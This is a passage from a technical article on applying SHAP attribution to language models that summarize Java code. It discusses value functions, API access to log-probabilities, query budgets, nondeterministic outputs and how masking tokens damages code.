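The correct paraphrase shares only the word "is" with the original, so the comparator scores it as an almost complete change. It scores the summary with the opposite meaning as close to the original because only one word differs. If hiding `boolean` produces the paraphrase and hiding `%` produces the mistake, word counts give a drop of 0.86 for `boolean` and 0.17 for `%`. A ranking based on these drops would put the return type far above the operator the method uses to test for even numbers.

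Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest looking for value functions that capture meaning better, perhaps with a language model as the judge. A common alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings should help with the paraphrase, but it may not help much with "even" and "odd", because the two sentences are about the same subject and such sentences often get similar embeddings.

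IBM's toolkit has other ways to measure how much a response changes, for use with a method called CELL, which looks for a small change to the prompt that causes a large change in the response. One is natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It suits this case well because the two correct summaries follow from each other and the "odd" summary contradicts both. Another is a preference model, which estimates how much worse the new response is as an answer to the original prompt. It could give two very different answers the same score if both were good, so it measures loss of quality more than change in content.

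Text similarity can also mislead when the output is code, because differently written code can behave the same way. `number % 2 == 0` and `(number & 1) == 0` give the same result for every Java integer, but a comparator that counts shared text will register a change. Running both versions on test inputs would show no difference. For this reason, Vitale and colleagues' method, FeatureSHAP, uses comparators chosen for the programming task.

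Paraphrasing can still affect the scores under teacher forcing. If hiding `boolean` makes a model more likely to start with "Returns", the probability of the original first word, "Checks", falls even though the meaning hasn't changed. But the researcher can look at the scores for "even" alone, which a different opening affects much less because the original words before it are already in place. A single similarity score for the whole response mixes the change of style with the change of meaning.

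Comparators still have some merit. People who use a proprietary model see its text but never its probabilities, and a programmer may not care that "even" became less likely if the summary stayed the same. For that programmer, a comparator that treated equivalent summaries as the same would be a sensible value function in its own right, but TF-IDF doesn't do this.

### Does TokenSHAP compute Shapley values?

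Horovicz and Goldshmidt score each token by taking the mean similarity over all the sampled prompts that include it and subtracting the mean over all those that leave it out. They describe these scores as Shapley values, but their method weights every prompt equally, while the Shapley formula gives each subset a weight that depends on its size.

If the algorithm tried every subset, the result would be

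$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{|F|-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The difference between the mean score with a feature present and the mean score without it is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists know as a measure of voting power. Banzhaf values lack the efficiency property, so they need not sum to the total credit. Suppose a comment, the name and the return expression are each enough for a perfect summary, which scores 1. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. The mean score with the comment present is 1, and the mean without it is 3/4, because only the empty subset scores 0 among the four that omit the comment. Each feature therefore has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the three values sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

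Shapley's and Banzhaf's rules always rank three features the same way, but they can disagree when there are four or more, and in long inputs they give weight to quite different versions of the code. Shapley's rule gives equal total weight to each possible number of visible tokens, so nearly complete code counts as much as half-complete code. Banzhaf's rule weights every subset equally, and more than 99% of the subsets of 200 tokens have between 80 and 120 visible. A Banzhaf value for a token in a 200-token method therefore measures, almost entirely, the token's effect when about half the method is missing.

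In practice TokenSHAP never tries every subset of a long prompt. It always includes the prompts with exactly one token removed, then adds random ones according to a sampling ratio, so the weights change again with the sample. At a ratio of 0, only the leave-one-out prompts remain. For the three features of `isEven` from the earlier example, the scores before normalization are:

| | Name | Return expression | Return type |
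|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| TokenSHAP, all subsets | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| TokenSHAP, sampling ratio 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

At a ratio of 0, the similarity without the return expression is 0.8 and the average of the other two prompts is 0.75, so its score is −0.05. Revealing the return expression never makes the summary less like the original in this example, although the negative score suggests that it does. The scores at this setting always add up to 0, so unless they are all equal, some will be negative regardless of the tokens' actual effects. The ranking is the same as for leave-one-out, so it can also miss the importance of features that can stand in for each other.

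A copy of the TokenSHAP code adapted to classify financial news then removes the negative signs by rescaling the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The three features would get 1, 0.33 and 0. Because the top token always gets 1, however little removing it changed the output, a score of 1 in one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1 in another.

These problems don't come from using a comparator. A researcher could feed the comparator's values to permutation sampling or Kernel SHAP, which do estimate Shapley values, but would still have to choose a comparator that fits the task.

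### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

As of late 2026, OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities of generated tokens for some models. Anthropic's interface for OpenAI-style requests and Google's Gemini 3 models return none. Teacher forcing requires log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, and none of the three companies documents a way to get them through these interfaces.

OpenAI's API reference lists an option to return log-probabilities for the model's messages, but none for the user's input. It is less clear which models support this option. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, none of which is still OpenAI's newest model. Requesting log-probabilities for two or more alternative tokens at each position caused server errors on all but GPT-5.1, though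 another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The users who posted their code had turned off the models' reasoning. For other GPT-5 models, the thread quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got an empty list of log-probabilities whenever he also requested output in a fixed JSON structure.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. According to the same page, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and researchers often set it to 0 to make outputs more repeatable. They can't do that with these models,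 which makes SHAP harder to use because a summary may change between two queries even if the input stays the same.

Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer Gemini models. The Google Cloud API reference still describes a setting that returns them for output tokens, and Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to use it. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why those two models returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the feature had worked on Gemini 3 and 3.1 until requests suddenly began to fail. Researchers planning a study that needs log-probabilities should therefore test the exact model first,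 and save the results while the feature still works.

Log-probabilities of generated tokens are of limited use to SHAP because they may describe words that weren't in the original summary. Suppose a model's original summary of `isEven` begins with "Checks". With the function's name hidden, the model instead writes "Returns true if the remainder is zero", with a probability of 0.8 for "Returns". One can still read the probability of "Checks" if the API lists it among the alternatives for that position. But the later probabilities aren't comparable with those of the original summary, because each depends on the new opening.

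A question with a one-token answer avoids the need for teacher forcing. A researcher could ask the model, "Does this method test whether a number is even? Answer yes or no," and read the probability of "yes" for every masked version of the code. If "yes" always appears in the returned list of token probabilities, its log-odds are the same as teacher forcing would give. The SHAP scores would then explain the answer to this question but not the summary, which the model might have written without relying on the same code tokens. The researcher could also put the start of the original summary into the prompt and ask for the next word, but that takes a separate query for every output token and also changes the task.

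### When an open-weight model is the better choice

Someone who wants to know what a particular proprietary model relies on has to query that model. An open-weight model may have a different tokenizer and different training data, so its SHAP scores can't substitute for those of GPT-4 or Claude. But for questions about language models of code in general, or about SHAP itself, an open-weight model is usually better to study.

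The main reason to use an open-weight model instead is that its owner can't withhold the probabilities. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, the company's server software for such models can return log-probabilities for prompt tokens as well as generated ones if the operator switches this on. A researcher can then put the masked method and the original summary into one prompt and read the probability of every summary token from a single query. The downloaded weights also stay the same, so another researcher can repeat the experiment years later.

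*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes that computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and that each call is typically cheaper on a model one runs oneself. If the model's gradients are accessible, one can also use a faster version of SHAP that requires them.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are hard to explain even with open weights. Suppose a model's reasoning includes "the method returns true for even numbers", and the researcher supplies that reasoning along with the original summary. The word "even" will stay likely with the whole method hidden, since the model can copy it from the reasoning, so SHAP would give the code hardly any credit for the summary it led to. She would have to score the reasoning tokens as well, or let the model reason afresh about every masked input and compare the results. She can do either with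 an open-weight model. Claude 5 models reason by default, and Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface doesn't return the reasoning, so she can only compare the final answers there.

A researcher can also test a method on an open-weight model before using it on a proprietary one. IBM's toolkit lets her run the same explainer with either probability or text similarity, so she can check whether both rank the same Java tokens at the top for an open code model. If the rankings differ, there is little reason to trust the similarity-based one for a model whose probabilities are not public. Agreement is some evidence for the similarity measure, but only for models that write in a similar way.

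## How many queries does it take, and do the scores repeat?

Two runs of SHAP on the same method and model can produce different rankings for two reasons. The software tries only some of the possible subsets of tokens, and a new run may draw different ones. The model may also answer the same partly hidden prompt differently each time. More queries reduce both kinds of noise, but slowly.

### Close scores need a lot of queries

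In the `isEven` example, the name has a Shapley value of 0.55 and the return expression 0.35. An estimate from a single random order still ranks the return expression higher half the time, because whichever of the two comes first gets more credit. With five random orders, the return expression ranks higher only if it comes before the name in all five, which has a probability of about 3%.

Tokens in a real method often have much closer scores. Suppose two names in a 200-token method each give a hint worth 0.25, but other tokens usually reveal the same information first. One name adds 0.25 in 20% of orders and nothing in the rest, and the other adds 0.25 in 16% of them. Their Shapley values are 0.05 and 0.04. If their credits vary independently, permutation sampling gets the ranking wrong this often:

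| Random orders | Queries | Wrong ranking | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,010 | 30% | 23% |
| 100 | 20,100 | 20% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 201,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

Real models show the same pattern. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained a classifier's verdicts on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds for each. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model far smaller than today's. The table gives the average agreement between two runs, where a rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

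| Estimator | Rank correlation | Tokens shared by both top fives |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 |

With 200 samples, a token in one run's top five would probably be missing from the next run's. Permutation sampling repeated the full ranking best, but even its top five changed by one or two tokens. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the instability was already clear at 20 tokens, a tenth of the length of our 200-token method. Yang and colleagues also found that the average error in the scores was a poor predictor of how stable the ranking was. This may be because many scores are close together, so that tiny errors can reorder them.

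Some methods of hiding features add their own noise to the scores. With tabular data, SHAP usually fills a hidden feature with values from other records, so the scores depend on which records it draws. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on the same credit model and applicant that produced top-three lists with no feature in common, even though the model was confident that the applicant was a bad risk. The paper recommends treating the scores from a single run as one draw from a distribution. A fixed placeholder for hidden code avoids this noise, but the advice still applies whenever the software picks subsets of features at random.

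The Partition explainer, SHAP's default for text, doesn't pick subsets at random, so it returns the same scores every time if the model's answers are fixed. The scores can still be inaccurate, because the explainer divides credit equally within groups when the query budget runs out.

### The cost of a study

According to SHAP's documentation, its sampling explainer queries the model $2M + 2048$ times by default for $M$ features. The documented default is the same for RAPIDS's own version of Kernel SHAP. A 200-token method therefore takes 2,448 calls.

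Li and colleagues compared six models on 68 Java methods, which makes 408 explanations. If every method had 200 tokens and the researchers took one answer per prompt, a study of that size would need the following number of calls:

| Assumed budget | One method, one model | 68 methods, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Partition explainer, default | 500 | 204,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, default | 2,448 | 998,784 |
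| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 5,025 | 2,050,200 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 8,000 | 3,264,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 1,000 orders | 201,000 | 82,008,000 |

At one second per call, a million calls made one after another would take more than 11 days. Sending them in parallel would take less time but cost the same. The last row shows what it would take to separate the two names above with about 99% reliability, which few research budgets would allow.

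### The same prompt, a different answer

A model on a shared server often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make its answers repeat. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. Because computers round numbers as they add, different groupings can give slightly different results. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the sentence may change with it.

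Providers can also update a model without telling anyone, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out. OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that help users track such changes, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company still warns of small differences between responses to identical requests. If a study runs for days and tests one method after another, an update partway through could look like a difference between the early methods and the late ones. *Belief-State Engine* ran the methods it was comparing on the same day. Someone using SHAP could also resend a few complete prompts at intervals to check whether the answers have drifted.

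Teacher forcing avoids random word choices, but the probabilities can vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they vary most when they are between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. SHAP's log-odds may still vary noticeably near 0 or 1, though, since a change in probability from 0.99 to 0.991 shifts them about as much as a change from 0.5 to 0.525.

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove this noise. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that returned identical tokens and log-probabilities for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether it processed the prompts one at a time or in a batch of 32. The test covered only outputs of at most eight tokens.

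With a proprietary model, a researcher has to average the noise away. Let $\sigma_o^2$ be the variance in a token's credit from one order to the next, and $\sigma_a^2$ the extra variance from random answers. With $m$ orders and $r$ answers to every prompt, the variance of the token's estimated score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_o^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{r}\right)$$

Doubling $r$ takes as many queries as doubling $m$ but reduces only the second term. It's therefore better to use queries for new orders than for repeated answers, apart from a few repeats to measure how noisy the model is.

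### Which Shapley properties survive random answers

The distinguishing properties of Shapley values assume that a subset of the input always has the same value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot and colleagues work out what happens when it doesn't. They compare four methods: exact Shapley values with a new model answer each time the formula needs one, exact Shapley values with stored answers, the sliding window, and leave-one-out.

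| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails when the model is queried again for the same subset and gives a different answer, because each subset's value is used in several features' scores. If the only features are the name N and the return expression R, the value of {N} has a weight of +1/2 in the name's score and -1/2 in the return expression's score. These terms cancel when both scores use the same answer. If the value is 0.7 in the first query and 0.5 in the second, the sum of the scores is off by 0.1.

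The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it makes no difference in any comparison the method observes. Suppose the model starts its summary with "Checks" half the time and "Returns" the other half, and a comment in the code has no influence on this. Some of the observed comparisons will almost certainly differ by chance, so a single run of SHAP will usually give the comment a nonzero score, even though its average score over many runs would be zero.

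Storing the answer to each subset and reusing it restores all three properties. It also reduces the number of calls for $n$ features from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. The scores are then exact Shapley values for the stored answers, but a second run that starts with an empty store can give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores more stable, but it doesn't restore efficiency if the method draws new answers each time it computes the average. Storing the average would make the scores more stable and restore efficiency, but it would require more calls than storing a single answer.

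Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed has a similar effect to storing the model's responses, as far as the provider honors those settings. But SHAP then explains only the most likely summary, and its scores may not describe the other summaries a programmer sees when using the model at a temperature of 1.

Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. They gave it lists of symptoms and asked for a likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. As the number of symptoms changed, the scores from stored answers stayed closest to those from new answers. Leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. They repeated the comparison at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. In a separate test with four to ten features, the running time of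 both exact methods grew exponentially, while leave-one-out and the sliding window grew roughly linearly.

The proofs are more useful than this experiment, which supports few conclusions about code. It used a low temperature of 0.2 and only ten symptoms, far fewer features than a 200-token input has. The reference scores it compared against were also noisy. Cosine similarity can stay high even when the ranking changes. For example, swapping the scores of the name and the return expression in `isEven` changes which one comes first, but the two sets of scores still have a cosine of 0.91.

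### Reasoning models and coding agents

Naudot and colleagues note that reasoning models make every call more expensive. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, explaining one 200-token method with Kernel SHAP's default budget requires almost five million tokens of reasoning.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, among some older open models, reasoning models gave more repeatable answers than ordinary chat models, even though the extra text gives them more places to diverge. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy over repeated samples was 14.3 for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16.4 for a chat model of the same size. For models with 8 billion parameters, it was 27.1 and 31.5. These results may not apply to summaries, because a model can reach the same letter by different routes, and a summary leaves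 much more room for variation than a choice among a few options.

A model may also be less predictable when part of the code is hidden. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measures the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model kept writing. Code full of placeholders is also unexpected input, so repeating only the complete prompt could lead you to underestimate the noise in a SHAP run.

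Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as features. That would show which steps the answer depends on, but not which code tokens led to those steps.

Coding agents pose a more basic problem because they have no fixed input to mask. An agent might receive a bug report, search the project, open a few files, run the tests and then edit the code. The model's input at each step includes whatever the earlier steps retrieved. If a researcher hides a function name in one file, the agent's search may miss that file, and the agent will read something else instead.

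She could freeze the record of a run, hide parts of it and ask the model for its next action. This is ordinary SHAP with a long input, but it explains only one step. Or she could hide code in the project itself and rerun the whole agent. This measures what the final edit depends on, but if a run takes 30 model calls, 2,448 masked versions take 73,440 calls. The agent might also restore the hidden code from the project's version history, which would make that code look unimportant.

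Small random differences in answers also add up over a run. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going differently, two runs from the same starting point will match throughout only about 55% of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* ran a simple test of this kind, giving models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. Messages that upset the plan raised the branching factor more than messages that reported normal progress. The test covered only one step, so it doesn't show how much whole runs diverge.

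### Getting more out of each query

The eight values in the `isEven` table follow from four numbers, one for each feature on its own and one for the overlap between the name and the return expression. Anyone who knew these numbers could calculate the Shapley values without further queries.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for a short description of this kind for inputs with up to about 1,000 features. It assumes that only a few combinations of features matter much, and uses a version of the Fourier transform to write the value function as a sum of terms, one for each combination. It then chooses masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme used to recover messages from noisy radio signals, so that the pattern of outputs identifies the large terms. With the paper's settings, this takes about $3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$ queries for $n$ features,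 or roughly 29,000 for 200 tokens.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX because it also assumes that if a combination of three features matters, smaller combinations of the same features usually matter too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, when a combination was among the largest terms, more than 80% of the combinations with one fewer feature were too. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits decision trees to the results and reads the important combinations off the trees. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues tested it with $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ queries, or about 3,100 to 12,200 for 200 tokens, which is still more than Kernel SHAP's default.

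The extra queries give a better description of the model. Butler and colleagues had each method predict the model's output on new random masks, and ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better on average than a linear formula with one score per feature. They also note that SHAP scores did worse on this test than predicting the average output every time. The test is a little unfair to SHAP, because random masks hide about half the tokens, while Shapley's rule gives as much weight to nearly complete inputs as to half-hidden ones.

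Kang and colleagues give an example of what scores for individual words can miss. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

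Neither assumption is certain to hold for code. In `!isNotReady()`, deleting either `!` or `Not` reverses the meaning, while deleting both restores it. If the model's summary changes with the meaning, the two tokens matter as a pair but neither has a term of its own, a structure that ProxySPEX's decision trees handle badly. Even an exact SHAP calculation would miss both tokens, because each has a Shapley value of 0 in this two-feature case. The published tests used text and images rather than programs. They also used probabilities or similar internal scores, which many proprietary models no longer provide.

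Yang and colleagues train a small model to predict the scores directly. It was up to 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, and it always gives the same scores for the same text. But they first had to explain about 5,000 training examples, using 25 random orders for each. Doing the same for 200-token methods would take about 25 million calls to each model under study, so the approach makes sense only for someone with a huge number of methods to explain.

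*MaxShapley* (2025) scores retrieved documents in systems that use them to answer questions. A language model breaks the answer into key points and judges how well each document supports them, and the method calculates Shapley values from these judgments. On one dataset, Kernel SHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens to identify the relevant documents equally well. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because it doesn't rerun the system with documents missing, so its scores show which documents support the answer, not which ones the system relied on.

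For code, the simplest way to save queries is to use fewer features. A method divided into ten statements or blocks has only 1,024 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. That takes less than half of the default budget for 200 tokens and removes the sampling error. She learns nothing about individual names and operators, but at the usual budgets their ranking might change on a second run anyway.

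## What happens to the scores when tokens are cut out of code?

To score a token, SHAP needs to know what the model would write without it. But a method with one token missing is rarely something a programmer would write. The table shows what happens to `isEven` under several masks, or ways of hiding part of it:

| Change | What the model reads | Result in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `%` | `return number 2 == 0;` | Syntax error |
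| Replace `%` with an ellipsis | `return number ... 2 == 0;` | Syntax error |
| Rename `number` in the parameter list only | `isEven(int v) { return number % 2 == 0; }` | Undefined name |
| Delete `== 0` | `return number % 2;` | Type error, since the method promises true or false |
| Delete `% 2` | `return number == 0;` | Valid, but tests for zero |
| Rename the method `m` | `m(int number) { return number % 2 == 0; }` | Valid, with the same behavior |

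Only renaming the method removes information without also breaking the code or changing what it does. Deleting `% 2` changes what the code does, which is harder to notice than a syntax error. A model that reads the new code correctly will write "Checks whether a number is zero", and SHAP will record a large change. That change occurs because the model was reading a different program, with a name that contradicts its body, not because it was missing information.

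SHAP usually hides many tokens at once, so most of its inputs are damaged. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, give an idea of how often cutting breaks code. For one of their models, they generated an average of 351 shortened versions of each Java method, of which only about 37 were still valid.

### Lost information and damaged code

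Deleting a token can change the output because the model needed the token, or because the model reacts to broken code. A chat model that reads `return number 2 == 0;` may well reply that an operator seems to be missing. It might make a similar complaint about a missing closing brace, even though the brace doesn't help show that the code checks for even numbers. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) argues that many tokens are required by the syntax but carry no useful information for a summary. Any score these tokens get from deletion comes from the model's reaction to broken code.

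For a name, one can measure the effect of losing its information separately from the effect of breaking the syntax. Suppose the summary's similarity to the original is 0.9 when the method is renamed `m`, and 0.6 when the name is deleted, leaving `public boolean (int number)`. Losing the information then accounts for 0.1 of the drop, and the broken syntax for the other 0.3. The same test isn't possible for `%`, because Java has no neutral operator to replace it with.

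Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Is the Best*, ran an experiment that partly separates the two effects. They removed whole categories of tokens from Java code and had models match the code to descriptions. They trained CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older models, on code with the same kinds of tokens missing, so these models could get used to the gaps. GPT-4 received the cut code without retraining. The table shows how far each model's score fell, relative to its score on the full code:

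| Removed | Share of tokens | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, operators and other symbols | 51% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Control structures, such as `if` and its condition | 12% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 23.5% |
| Method calls | 37% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 17.6% |
| Method signature | 16% | 12.7% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| Random tokens | 50% | 17.8% | 14.4% | 25.9% |

The retrained models scored nearly as well without any symbols, although symbols make up half of the code. GPT-4's scores fell more in every row, as one would expect if part of the drop came from damage that a model can learn to ignore.

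GPT-4's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other two, though, because it took a different test, one with 400 yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues explain its losses another way, saying that GPT-4 reasons through the code step by step and therefore needs the control structures and calls. Its results are also erratic. When Wang and colleagues removed the tokens they considered least important, GPT-4 got 71% of the answers right with 20% of the tokens gone, and 87% with half gone.

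Retraining the model can also help. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, fine-tuned a small code model on inputs with randomly dropped tokens before testing which tokens it needed, so the partial code in the test resembled its training data. This requires access to the model's weights, and the resulting scores describe the retrained model rather than the one people use.

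### Names that occur more than once

The name `number` occurs twice in `isEven`, so when SHAP hides one occurrence, the other can still be in the input. If any one of a name's $k$ occurrences gives the model all the information in the name, the occurrences are interchangeable and each gets $1/k$ of the credit. A name worth 0.5 in total that occurs ten times scores 0.05 in each place, so every occurrence ranks below a literal that occurs once and scores 0.1.

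Names can also survive where a researcher doesn't think to look. Rabin and colleagues tested Code2Vec, a small model that predicts a method's name from its body, on an Android method called `onCreate`. They cut the method down to the shortest valid version for which the model still gave the right name:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

Every sign of Android is gone, but the body still calls another method named `onCreate`. If a researcher studying summaries hid only the name at the top of such a method, the model could copy the name from the call. It can also copy the name from a comment that mentions it, or from the body of a method that calls itself.

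The obvious remedy is to replace every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder. This also solves the problem of broken code, because `isEven` is still valid and does the same thing when `v` replaces `number` throughout. But the score then measures the effect of the name as a whole, so it can't show whether the model relied on the parameter list or the return expression. The software also needs a parser to distinguish variables that share a name, such as a separate `i` in each of two loops in one method. The remedy works only for names, not for operators or keywords.

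The score for a whole name can differ from the sum of the scores for its occurrences. Suppose a name occurs three times, a comment contains the same information, and any one of the four is enough for a perfect summary. If SHAP scores the four separately, each gets 0.25, so the name's occurrences add up to 0.75. If SHAP hides the three occurrences together, the name and the comment get 0.5 each.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) consistently renamed identifiers throughout Python classes and had GPT-4o grade models' summaries of the code out of 100. Scores for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 and for DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7, with Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick in between. GPT-4o recognized one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but after the renaming it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game.

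The result depends on the kind of code. On solutions to programming contests, where many names are already single letters, no model lost more than 5.6 points. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that models could still recognize most implementations of known algorithms after the identifiers were replaced with random names.

Even a valid renaming may do more than remove information. Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on its variable names. Renaming still reduced first-try accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest solutions. They conclude that models use names to retrieve memorized patterns. Strange names might also make code harder for a model to follow, much as broken syntax does.

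### Filling the gap with realistic code

Another remedy is to replace the hidden token with a likely one, proposed by a model trained like BERT to guess hidden words. But given `isEven` and a gap between `number` and `2 == 0`, that model's best guess is probably `%`. The summary then stays the same, and `%` gets a score of zero. This score correctly measures what `%` adds to the rest of the code, but it doesn't show whether the model being explained uses `%`.

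If the researcher rules out the original token, the guess might be `+`, and the method would then test whether the number is −2. The guess for the method's name might be `isOdd`, the kind of misleading name that did so much harm in Shen and colleagues' test. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 even kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. A token's score may therefore measure how badly its replacement misleads the model.

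One can reduce the dependence on a single replacement by averaging over many. There are two ways to do this. Let $x_S$ be the visible tokens of the actual program and $X_{\bar S}$ the random content that fills the hidden positions. If $f$ is the model's output, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

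Marginal Shapley values use the first formula, which fills the gaps without regard to the visible tokens, while conditional Shapley values use the second, which fills them only with content that plausibly fits those tokens. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one because it is much easier to compute.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. In their example, a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that are always the same as each other. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. If both inputs are 1, the values are:

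| Visible | none | first | second | both | Score of first | Score of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional version gives the ignored input half of the credit, because knowing its value also reveals the value of the other input. The same applies to repeated identifiers. In valid code, the `number` in the return expression has to match the one in the parameter list, so the conditional version would give the `number` in the return expression credit even if the model used only the parameter list.

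Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the question. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Following the marginal scores reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional scores. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of those 40 genes because they gave credit to genes that carried relevant information even if the model did not use them.

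On that reasoning, someone who wants to know what a code model uses should prefer marginal values. But both tests used linear models on tables of numbers, where an odd combination of values is still a usable input. For code, the marginal version would fill the hidden positions of `isEven` with tokens from an unrelated method. The input might then contain `return number ) 2 == i;`, so the syntax would be broken again.

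The conditional version produces sensible programs, but it needs a second model to write them, and the scores depend on what that model is likely to generate. Using ten fill-ins for every mask also raises Kernel SHAP's default for a 200-token method from 2,448 calls to 24,480. Replacing the tokens with an ellipsis takes only one call per mask, but it matches neither definition because it compares the code with a single artificial alternative. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third version that accounts for features causing one another. Applying it to code would require a theory of which tokens cause which.

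### Tokens, names or statements

Deleting whole statements does less damage than deleting single tokens, because the remaining code usually still parses, although it may not compile. If `int count = 0;` is deleted, every later use of `count` refers to an undefined variable. Deleting the only statement in `isEven` leaves a method that declares a return type but returns nothing. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) describes DietCode, a method that shortens programs by removing whole statements and then individual tokens. The paper acknowledges that the remaining code never runs.

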